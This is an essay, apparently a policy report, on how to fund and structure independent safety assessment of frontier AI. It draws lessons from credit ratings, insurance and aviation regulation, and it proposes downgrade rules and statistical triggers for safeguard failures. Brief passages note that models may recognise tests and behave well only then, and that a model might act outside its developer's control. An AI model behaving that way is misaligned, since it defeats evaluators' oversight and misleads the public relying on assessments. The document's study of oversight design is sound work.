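Verifiers could also depend on each client far more than Moody's did, because few companies are large enough to need a verifier under the FRONTIER Act. A verifier with three clients paying equal fees would get a third of its income from each, whereas Enron provided less than a quarter of one percent of Moody's revenue. Manso's argument that a small fee from the rated company can be harmless would not apply to such a verifier.

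Supporters answer that the government can revoke a lenient verifier's licence. Weil thinks this defeats the purpose of using verifiers, because officials would need enough expertise to overrule them, and a government with that expertise would have less reason to use them. He overstates the problem a little, since rechecking a sample of tests takes far fewer experts than running all of them. But officials can only recheck repeatable work, and much of a verifier's work would be judgement about events that have never happened.

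Officials may also hesitate to revoke a licence if few other verifiers could take over the work. After 2008, investors distrusted the three large rating agencies but continued to use them.

### Insurers as verifiers

Weil would require AI developers to carry liability insurance and leave safety checks to the insurers. An insurer that underestimated a risk would have to pay when the harm occurred. It could employ the same kinds of specialists as a verifier or hire an independent firm, which would answer to an insurer that loses money if the assessment is wrong. The government would set the minimum cover and make sure insurers could pay, but would not have to judge whether a particular model was safe.

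Policies would last a year and cover the developer as a whole. A new frontier training run, a decision to release a model's weights or an unexpected capability would lead the insurer to reconsider the terms, and it could then raise the premium or demand a fix. A higher premium works like a gradual downgrade and needn't have a cliff effect. Refusing cover would be much closer to revocation, because a developer that found no other insurer could not legally continue.

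Weil admits that premiums would not properly reflect the worst catastrophes. If a harm has a yearly probability *p* and causes damage *L*, and the insurer can pay at most *K*, its expected cost is

*p* × min(*L*, *K*).

The example below uses invented probabilities and an insurer with $20 billion. The larger loss is Weil's figure for what Covid-19 cost the United States.

| | Serious accident | Catastrophe |
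| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance in a year | 2% | 0.1% |
| Damage | $1 billion | $16 trillion |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $16 billion |
| Insurer's expected cost per year | $20 million | $20 million |

The catastrophe's expected damage is 800 times greater, but both risks add the same amount to the premium. Making the catastrophe ten times less likely would prevent $14.4 billion of expected damage a year but save the insurer only $18 million. The premium would therefore give the developer almost no reason to spend more than $18 million a year on preventing the catastrophe.

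Weil therefore wants other measures for catastrophes. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones, and public bodies would continue to oversee the most extreme risks. All frontier developers could share the cost of a disaster that one of them caused, as US nuclear operators do under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Courts could also award punitive damages after a near miss.

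He also argues that many precautions reduce both kinds of harm. The break-in at Hugging Face involved failures of containment and safeguards that could also lead to something much worse. His argument is convincing for containment and security, but less so for help with biological weapons, where there may be few small accidents to make an insurer insist on better protection.

Developers would still choose their insurers, so an insurer could win business by undercharging. It would soon lose money if claims were frequent, but if they were rare, the losses might not come for years. AIG sold protection against defaults that it considered extremely unlikely, then had too little cash when the contracts required it to post collateral. Its credit default swaps were not regulated as insurance, so the case supports strict capital rules but doesn't prove that insurance can't work. A flaw shared by many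 AI models could hurt several clients of the same insurer at once, much as one wrong assumption about house prices hurt many mortgage securities.

### Testing Weil's main examples

Weil gives several examples of insurers improving safety, such as setting up boiler inspections and making aviation cover depend on airworthiness and pilots' qualifications. One of the two product-testing organisations he says most about is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tests electrical goods and other products. It began in 1894 with the support of fire insurers, who needed honest advice about electricity because they paid when buildings burned down. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it could injure, whereas an AI system can harm people who have never used it.

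UL thus changed who paid it, as S&P did in 1974. If being paid by insurers had kept UL honest, its tests should have become less reliable after the change. Weil gives no evidence that they did, and he accepts that the current arrangement works. His explanation may be right, but UL also has an easier job, because another laboratory can test the same model of toaster and dangerous toasters cause enough fires to expose a careless tester.

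His other main example is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars, including on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. American car insurers fund it because safer cars mean fewer claims. The institute is a better example for AI, since its ratings also protect people who didn't buy the car.

But unlike the insurers in Weil's proposal, the institute has no money at stake in any one rating, and manufacturers don't choose it. Car insurers support it jointly, which makes it closer to an industry fund than to a system where each developer picks the insurer that assesses it. Car owners are also the ones who must buy insurance, so the closest equivalent for AI would be to require businesses that use a model to buy it.

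Because car crashes are common, insurers can use thousands of claims to check whether highly rated cars are safer. They could check an AI model's rating against its everyday failures in the same way, but not against a catastrophe that has never occurred.

### Stronger audits and other ways to pay for them

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, based on how much an auditor can find out. They consider level 1 the best of current practice and want it to be the minimum for frontier AI. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the developer's statements and look at the whole company as well as its models. They recommend that the leading developers move to level 2 soon. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out that the developer had deceived it about anything important.

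These limits apply no matter who pays. An insurer that relies on the developer's own statements can misjudge a model as badly as a verifier the developer hires, although the insurer has more reason to demand better access.

Brundage and colleagues list four alternatives to funding from philanthropists and AI developers, and these could be combined. Credit ratings and similar cases suggest how each might go wrong.

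| Who would pay | Main advantage | Likely weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate common harms | They have little reason to study losses beyond their capital |
| A pool run by a regulator | Developers can't reward a lenient auditor with higher fees | The regulator may want lenient results in a crisis |
| Businesses that use AI in high-stakes work | They need to know whether the system is safe for them | They may resist a downgrade of a system they have built on, and others can use the results without paying |
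| A levy on the industry | No auditor depends on one developer's payments | Developers may influence the body that spends the money |

Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but they recommend no single model because there is so little evidence. Weil and Ball are among the co-authors, though contributors don't necessarily endorse the whole paper. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and use standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor, whoever pays. They also propose a body to oversee auditors, with the power to revoke their accreditation, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States.

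A levy could be small. The FRONTIER Act would require a verifier for developers that spend at least $10 billion on AI over three years. If three developers each spent that minimum, a 1 percent levy on their spending would raise about $100 million a year in total. By comparison, the UK's AI Security Institute, one of the largest public evaluators, has reported £66 million in annual funding and more than 100 technical staff.

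However, a levy determines only where the money comes from. If developers could still choose which auditors received it, auditors would need to please them to get more work.

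## What the cases share, and a downgrade rule for an AI safety tier

The table compares the main cases from finance, Gujarat and AI.

| Case | What got worse | What delayed a lower grade | What followed | Who paid the assessor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enron, 2001 | Its cash and the truth of its accounts | Misleading answers, then hope of a merger | Bankruptcy four days after the last cuts | Enron |
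| AIG, 2008 | Its mortgage investments and its cash | Unclear; the agencies had already cut once in May | Larger collateral calls and a government rescue | AIG |
| Mortgage securities, 2004–2008 | The home loans behind them | A shared error about defaults, and fees from new deals | Mass downgrades and forced sales | The issuers |
| Companies past S&P's thresholds, 2008–2020 | Their debt ratios | S&P's wait to see whether the trouble would last | Negative action within a year in 32% of cases | The companies |
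| Companies with rating-linked loans, 2000–2016 | Their credit quality | The cost of a downgrade to the client | Higher interest | The companies |
| S&P's switch in 1974 | Nothing; only the payer changed | Not applicable | Higher grades | Investors, then issuers |
| Gujarat's plants, 2009–2010 | Their pollution | False audit reports | Under new rules, more honest reports and less pollution | The plants, then a central pool |
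| Frontier AI models, 2025–2026 | Developers' confidence that a model was below a danger level | Little delay before release; unknown afterwards | Stricter safeguards, then release | The developers, which grade themselves |

Most of the slow assessors had a reason to wait, and waiting did them little harm at the time. Faster downgrades would have warned Enron's lenders, but AIG's contracts required so much cash after a downgrade that an earlier one might only have brought the crisis forward. An AI assessor therefore needs to decide quickly, but the consequences of its decision should take effect gradually.

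Enron, AIG and the mortgage securities are famous because they went wrong, so they can't show how often downgrades come late. The studies of S&P's thresholds, rating-linked loans and Gujarat's plants deserve more weight because they covered hundreds or thousands of cases.

### A rule in seven steps

| Step | Basis |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Publish in advance the test results and events that open a review | Partly evidence: S&P acted more often after a breach of its published thresholds, though usually it did nothing |
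| 2. Put the system on a public watch list within one working day | Partly evidence: two-thirds of S&P's negative watch listings of governments led to downgrades |
| 3. Decide within 14 days, or the tier drops one level | Inference from Enron |
| 4. Add restrictions with each level lost, and suspend at once only for severe danger | Evidence: AIG's cliff, and agencies' reluctance when a downgrade was expensive |
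| 5. End every tier after six months unless the assessor renews it | Inference from how fast AI changes |
| 6. Review every system graded by a method that proves faulty | Evidence: the mortgage downgrades |
| 7. Ask for stronger evidence to restore a tier than to lower it | Inference from statistics and from other industries |

Even the steps marked as evidence draw on finance and pollution audits, so applying them to AI is an inference. The numbers of days are judgements. The steps could work under any of the funding options for AI assessors, but a developer that can replace its assessor at will could weaken every step.

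### What should open a review

The EU already has a list of events that should make an AI developer reassess a model. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) includes this list and gives developers of the most capable models a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Under the code, a developer explains why a model's risks are acceptable and names the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would fail. The developer must reassess the model if it has reason to believe the explanation no longer holds.

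| Trigger for a tier review | Closest provision in the EU Code |
| --- | --- |
| A test result past the published limit | A condition that the developer named in advance comes true |
| A serious incident | The same, including near misses and incidents with similar models |
| A change to the model | New training, tools, computing power or uses |
| Weaker safeguards | The developer reviews its whole safety framework |
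| Six months without renewal | An updated report every six months on the developer's most capable models, with exceptions |
| Refused access | None |

The Code sets firm deadlines for reporting incidents. A developer must tell the EU's AI Office within two days if its model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. The Code only requires the reassessment to be done in "a reasonable amount of time", which is why step 3 adds a deadline. If the developer changes the model deliberately, it must finish the reassessment before releasing the change. A tier should have the same condition, because a planned change can be assessed in advance, without 14 days of uncertainty.

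The Code also leaves the developer to judge whether a model's risks are acceptable. A developer that finds them unacceptable must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary (Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the Code's text). Enforcement by the European Commission, which can include recalls, was due to begin on 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

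An outside assessor can't react to incidents it never hears about. The European Union's medical device law, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), addresses this through the manufacturer's contract with the body that certifies its product. The contract must require the manufacturer to send the certifier its reports of safety problems, and must let the certifier suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate. An AI assessor could insist on the same terms before it starts work.

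The refused-access trigger needs a careful definition. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could speed up other developers. The trigger would not apply, because METR had seen the evidence. But much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't check which one fits best. So the trigger should also apply if a developer refuses to show the evidence to a second assessor who has agreed to keep it confidential. If the tier then falls, the public notice should give lack of evidence as the reason, so that nobody mistakes the downgrade for a finding of danger.

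### A trigger with numbers

Suppose a tier allows a system's safeguards to fail in up to 2 percent of attempts to get past them, and the assessor makes 500 attempts. A system exactly at the limit will fail ten times on average, but chance will often produce a few more failures. If 11 failures triggered a review, this acceptable system would be reviewed after 42 percent of tests. The assessor therefore needs a higher trigger, such as 17 failures.

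If *p* is the system's true failure rate and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least 17 failures is

Σ C(500, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(500 − *k*), summed from *k* = 17 to 500,

where C(500, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of 500.

| True failure rate | 17 or more failures in one test | 17 or more in each of two tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | Almost never | Almost never |
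| 2% | About 3% | Below 0.1% |
| 3% | 33% | 11% |
| 4% | 78% | 61% |

A false alarm rate of 3 percent adds up over repeated tests. If the assessor tests every month, a system exactly at the limit has a 27 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. That chance drops below 1 percent if the assessor repeats a failed test immediately and lowers the tier only if the system fails again.

The second test also lets more bad systems through. A system that fails 4 percent of the time, twice what the tier allows, now goes uncaught in 39 percent of rounds instead of 22 percent. With monthly rounds, though, the assessor would catch it within three rounds 94 percent of the time, so the main drawback of the second test is delay.

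A larger second test would do better. If the assessor follows a failed first test with 1,500 new attempts and sets the trigger at 45 failures, it will catch the 4 percent system about 77 percent of the time, and false alarms will stay well below 0.1 percent. Automated attempts probably use few enough resources to make this worthwhile.

One failed test should put the system on watch, and a second should lower its tier. If a serious incident has already pointed to the same weakness, one failed test should be enough to lower the tier. S&P seems to combine warning signs in a similar way. Huang and colleagues found that it was more likely to take negative action when a company had breached both main thresholds than just one.

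These figures are probably too optimistic, because attempts to get past safeguards are not really independent. If one technique works on 20 similar requests, a single weakness produces 20 failures. A tester who tries that technique will get a very different result from one who doesn't. The assessor should therefore count both the successful attempts and the different techniques behind them.

A 2 percent failure rate may also give too little protection, because someone who makes 100 independent attempts has an 87 percent chance of getting through at least once. Whether that is acceptable depends on what they get from the system and on whether the developer notices the first 50 attempts and closes the account.

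### The watch notice and the deadline

The watch notice should identify the trigger without explaining how to repeat an attack. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors, without undue influence over the conclusions. Three days would be enough for those corrections. The assessor should also publish a list of everyone who contacted it about the case. In the Enron case, the public learned about the banks' calls to Moody's only from a Senate investigation.

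Being on watch will harm a developer even if the system turns out to be fine. Huang and colleagues found that bond and share prices fell when S&P disclosed tighter thresholds, although no rating had changed. This is a reason to make the notice automatic, because an assessor that could choose when to publish it would be most tempted to spare its largest clients. The assessor should announce the end of a watch as prominently as its start.

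The deadline would have stopped Moody's from delaying its approved downgrade of Enron for three weeks. An AI assessor will usually have less reason to wait, because a lower tier does not in itself make a model more dangerous, whereas the Enron downgrade would have ended the merger. A developer's promise to repair a safeguard should not suspend the deadline, but a repair that passes the assessor's tests should.

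If the assessor hasn't decided after 14 days, the tier drops one level. This will sometimes penalise a safe system because its assessor was slow. Without the automatic drop, the assessor's easiest choice would always be to keep waiting, and no case in finance shows that a deadline alone would change that.

### Gradual restrictions and emergency suspension

The table gives one possible set of consequences. They apply only to the functions the trigger concerns, so a weakness in the safeguards against hacking would not stop people from using the model to translate letters.

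| Status | Consequence |
| --- | --- |
| Watch | No new high-risk uses |
| One level lower | No new customers; existing ones have 30 days to add protection or switch |
| Two levels lower | Only customers the developer has vetted may continue |
| Suspension | The affected functions stop at once |

Small penalties are useful only if they are imposed. Gujarat's regulator rarely acted against plants slightly over the pollution limit, and those plants changed little even when their auditors reported more honestly.

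The assessor can't control what other people write into their contracts. If every insurer and large customer cancelled at the same tier, the effects of a downgrade would be sudden even though the restrictions above are gradual. Developers should therefore give the assessor a list of contracts that depend on the tier, like the lists of rating triggers that Moody's requested after Enron.

Aviation has long had separate procedures for ordinary and urgent cases. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) moves to suspend or revoke a certificate, the holder can normally keep operating until the case ends. If safety requires it, the FAA can act immediately by emergency order, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. A suspension can last for a fixed period, such as 30 days, or until the holder shows that it meets the requirements.

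The FAA has used this power sparingly. GAO's *Aviation Safety* found emergency orders in 3 percent of the 137,506 enforcement cases the FAA closed in fiscal years 1990 to 1997, mostly against pilots. It also found that more than three-quarters of the cases that began with an emergency order ended in a suspension or revocation. The FAA's urgent judgements therefore usually held up, though some pilots or companies may have temporarily lost a certificate without good reason. Critics accused the agency both of acting too slowly and of using emergency orders too hastily.

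For AI, severe danger could mean that someone has stolen the model, that it is acting outside its developer's control, or that people are using it in an attack that could kill many. An emergency suspension should take effect before any appeal and end after 14 days unless the assessor confirms it.

### Expiry and the speed of new models

METR measures AI models by their time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. Between two half-yearly reviews it would therefore grow by a factor of

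2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2.

If the best model at one six-monthly review could handle ten-hour tasks, the best model at the next could handle tasks of about 32 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for the earlier trend from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, task length would grow by a factor of only 1.9 between reviews. Task length would now grow nearly as much in three months as it did in six months under the earlier trend, so reviews every three months would cover nearly as much growth as six-monthly reviews would have then.

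The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same 10 percent margin applies to the 3.6-month doubling time, the growth between reviews is 2.9-fold to 3.6-fold.

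A longer time horizon does not translate directly into more danger, or even into a fixed amount of extra ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that AI moved from three-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

The 3.2-fold growth in capability over six months comes from developers replacing their models with better ones. A new model should therefore never inherit its predecessor's tier, even if the predecessor passed its review a month earlier, and the assessor should test the new model before release. Six months is a more reasonable review interval for a model that stays the same, because changes in its tools, uses or safeguards would trigger a review anyway.

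A model can become less safe even if nobody changes it. Attackers may use newer models to find ways past its safeguards, and customers may give it more computing power for each task. The EU Code lets a developer skip the six-monthly update on a model if the developer will release a more capable one within a month. That directs attention to the newest model, but many customers may keep using the old one, so its tier should still expire on schedule.

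Renewal needn't repeat the full assessment. Brundage and colleagues suggest periodic in-depth assessments of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, and continuous automated monitoring of things that change fast, such as how the model behaves for customers. If the model hasn't changed, the assessor could rerun the safeguard tests with the latest attacks and check what people now use the model for. If nobody renews the tier, the public list should show it as expired rather than unsafe.

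### When a testing method fails

Many tiers may depend on the same test, so the assessor should record which methods each tier depends on. When a method proves faulty, the assessor should put every system graded with it on watch the same day and immediately stop using it to grade new systems. Moody's and S&P were slow to stop using faulty methods on new mortgage securities in 2007.

Aviation regulators work this way when they find a dangerous fault in one aircraft. Airways' *FAA Grounds MD-11, DC-10, MD-10* describes a 2025 emergency directive that the FAA extended to related aircraft because the fault was likely to exist in "other products of the same type design". Each aircraft was grounded until a mechanic had inspected it and made any necessary repairs.

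An AI assessor may not have enough staff to do the same. Suppose 40 systems depend on a faulty test and the assessor can review five a week. After 14 days it will have reviewed ten, and the automatic drop in step 3 would lower the tiers of the other 30 at once, even though those systems may be safe.

Shared faults therefore need their own timetable. The assessor should publish this timetable on the first day, review the systems that could do the most harm first, and restrict their riskiest functions until those reviews are done. It could allow eight weeks for the last systems. This leaves some doubtful tiers in place for longer, but it seems better than making every customer look for a replacement in the same week.

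### Restoring a tier

Medical device certifiers treat suspension and withdrawal differently. According to *CE certificate suspended or withdrawn*, guidance from the Dutch health inspectorate (IGJ), a manufacturer can regain a suspended certificate once its device complies with the law again, but after a withdrawal it must repeat the whole certification process. An AI assessor could likewise restore a suspended tier once the system meets the requirements again, and require a full new assessment after a revocation.

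The assessor needs good evidence that a system's failure rate is above 2 percent to lower its tier, and should need good evidence that the rate is now below 2 percent to restore it. For restoration, this means no more than four failures in a new test of 500 attempts. A system whose failure rate is still exactly 2 percent would pass this test about 3 percent of the time, and one whose rate is still 4 percent would almost never pass.

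A system with between 5 and 16 failures keeps its current tier. This gap prevents the system from switching back and forth between tiers by chance. In Löffler's model, this kind of buffer can make downgrades very late, but here it mostly delays upgrades.

A developer can repair a system well and still fail this standard. If the system's true failure rate has fallen to 1 percent, half the limit, it passes only 44 percent of the time. The developer could ask for a larger test. With 1,500 attempts and no more than 20 failures allowed, the same system would pass about 92 percent of the time, while a system at the limit would still pass less than 5 percent of the time.

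The assessor must count every restoration test, because a developer could otherwise keep testing a system until it passed by luck. A system exactly at the limit has a 25 percent chance of passing at least one of ten separate tests of 500 attempts each. Hiding the failed tests would be much like rating shopping.

### Whether developers would game the triggers

Companies clustered just inside the debt limits S&P published for them, and developers would probably do something similar. The assessor can publish the limit but keep the test questions secret, and write new attacks for each round so that a developer can't train its model to refuse a known list. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures instead of accepting ones the company selected.

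Some gaming would do no harm, because a developer that improves its safeguards just enough to pass tests it hasn't seen has still made the system safer. The danger is a system that does well on the test but badly elsewhere. The assessor can look for this by asking a second assessor to run different attacks of the same kind.

The limit also needs protection, because an assessor could avoid lowering a tier by raising the limit from 2 percent to 3 percent, much as S&P raised Oracle's debt limit and left the company's grade unchanged. No limit should change while a system that depends on it is on watch. Any other change should come with a published reason, apply to every system and start after a delay.

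A careful developer could still exploit the statistics by letting the true failure rate drift up to 3 percent. Each round of two tests would miss this 89 percent of the time, and monthly rounds would catch it within six months only about half the time. Larger tests would help, but they cost more, and no trigger can distinguish a failure rate of 2.1 percent from 2 percent at a reasonable price.

An assessor should also remain free to act when no trigger has been met, as S&P often did. This freedom gives clients a reason to lobby, so the assessor should explain in writing why it acted.

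Keeping test questions secret doesn't help against a model that recognises when it is being tested and behaves well only then. Evidence that models recognise a test should count as a fault in the testing method and trigger a review of every tier that relies on that method.

### Whether the steps would delay action

The steps could leave existing customers relying on a dangerous system's weak safeguards for more than six weeks after its first failed test. If that test comes on a Monday, the watch notice appears on Tuesday, but the tier may not fall for another 13 days, and existing customers then have 30 days to adjust.

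Acting at once on every bad result also has drawbacks. Singer and colleagues write that AI changes so quickly that governments may lock in policies that don't work if they make rules early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. An assessor faces a smaller version of this dilemma after each test. The watch helps because it limits new high-risk uses immediately and is easy to reverse.

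An assessor who could only revoke a tier or do nothing might also take longer than six weeks. Costlier downgrades of corporate borrowers came roughly five months later, which suggests that a harsher penalty can make an assessor slower to act.

Emergency suspension is for cases where six weeks would be far too long, but it works only if somebody is willing to use it. On 25 May 1979 a DC-10 airliner crashed in Chicago, killing 273 people. The FAA at first opposed grounding the other DC-10s, and an airline passengers' association went to court to force it, according to The Air Current's *Searching for 40-year-old lessons for Boeing in the grounding of the DC-10*. Twelve days after the crash, the agency grounded all 138 American DC-10s for 37 days. NZPA's *DC 10 ban may be lifted today*, a news agency report from the time, says the FAA planned to let them return under strict inspections and other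 restrictions.

The FAA could stop the aircraft from flying because airlines legally needed its approval. A private AI assessor can suspend a tier, but the model will keep running unless the developer agrees to stop it or a law or contract makes the tier a condition of its use.
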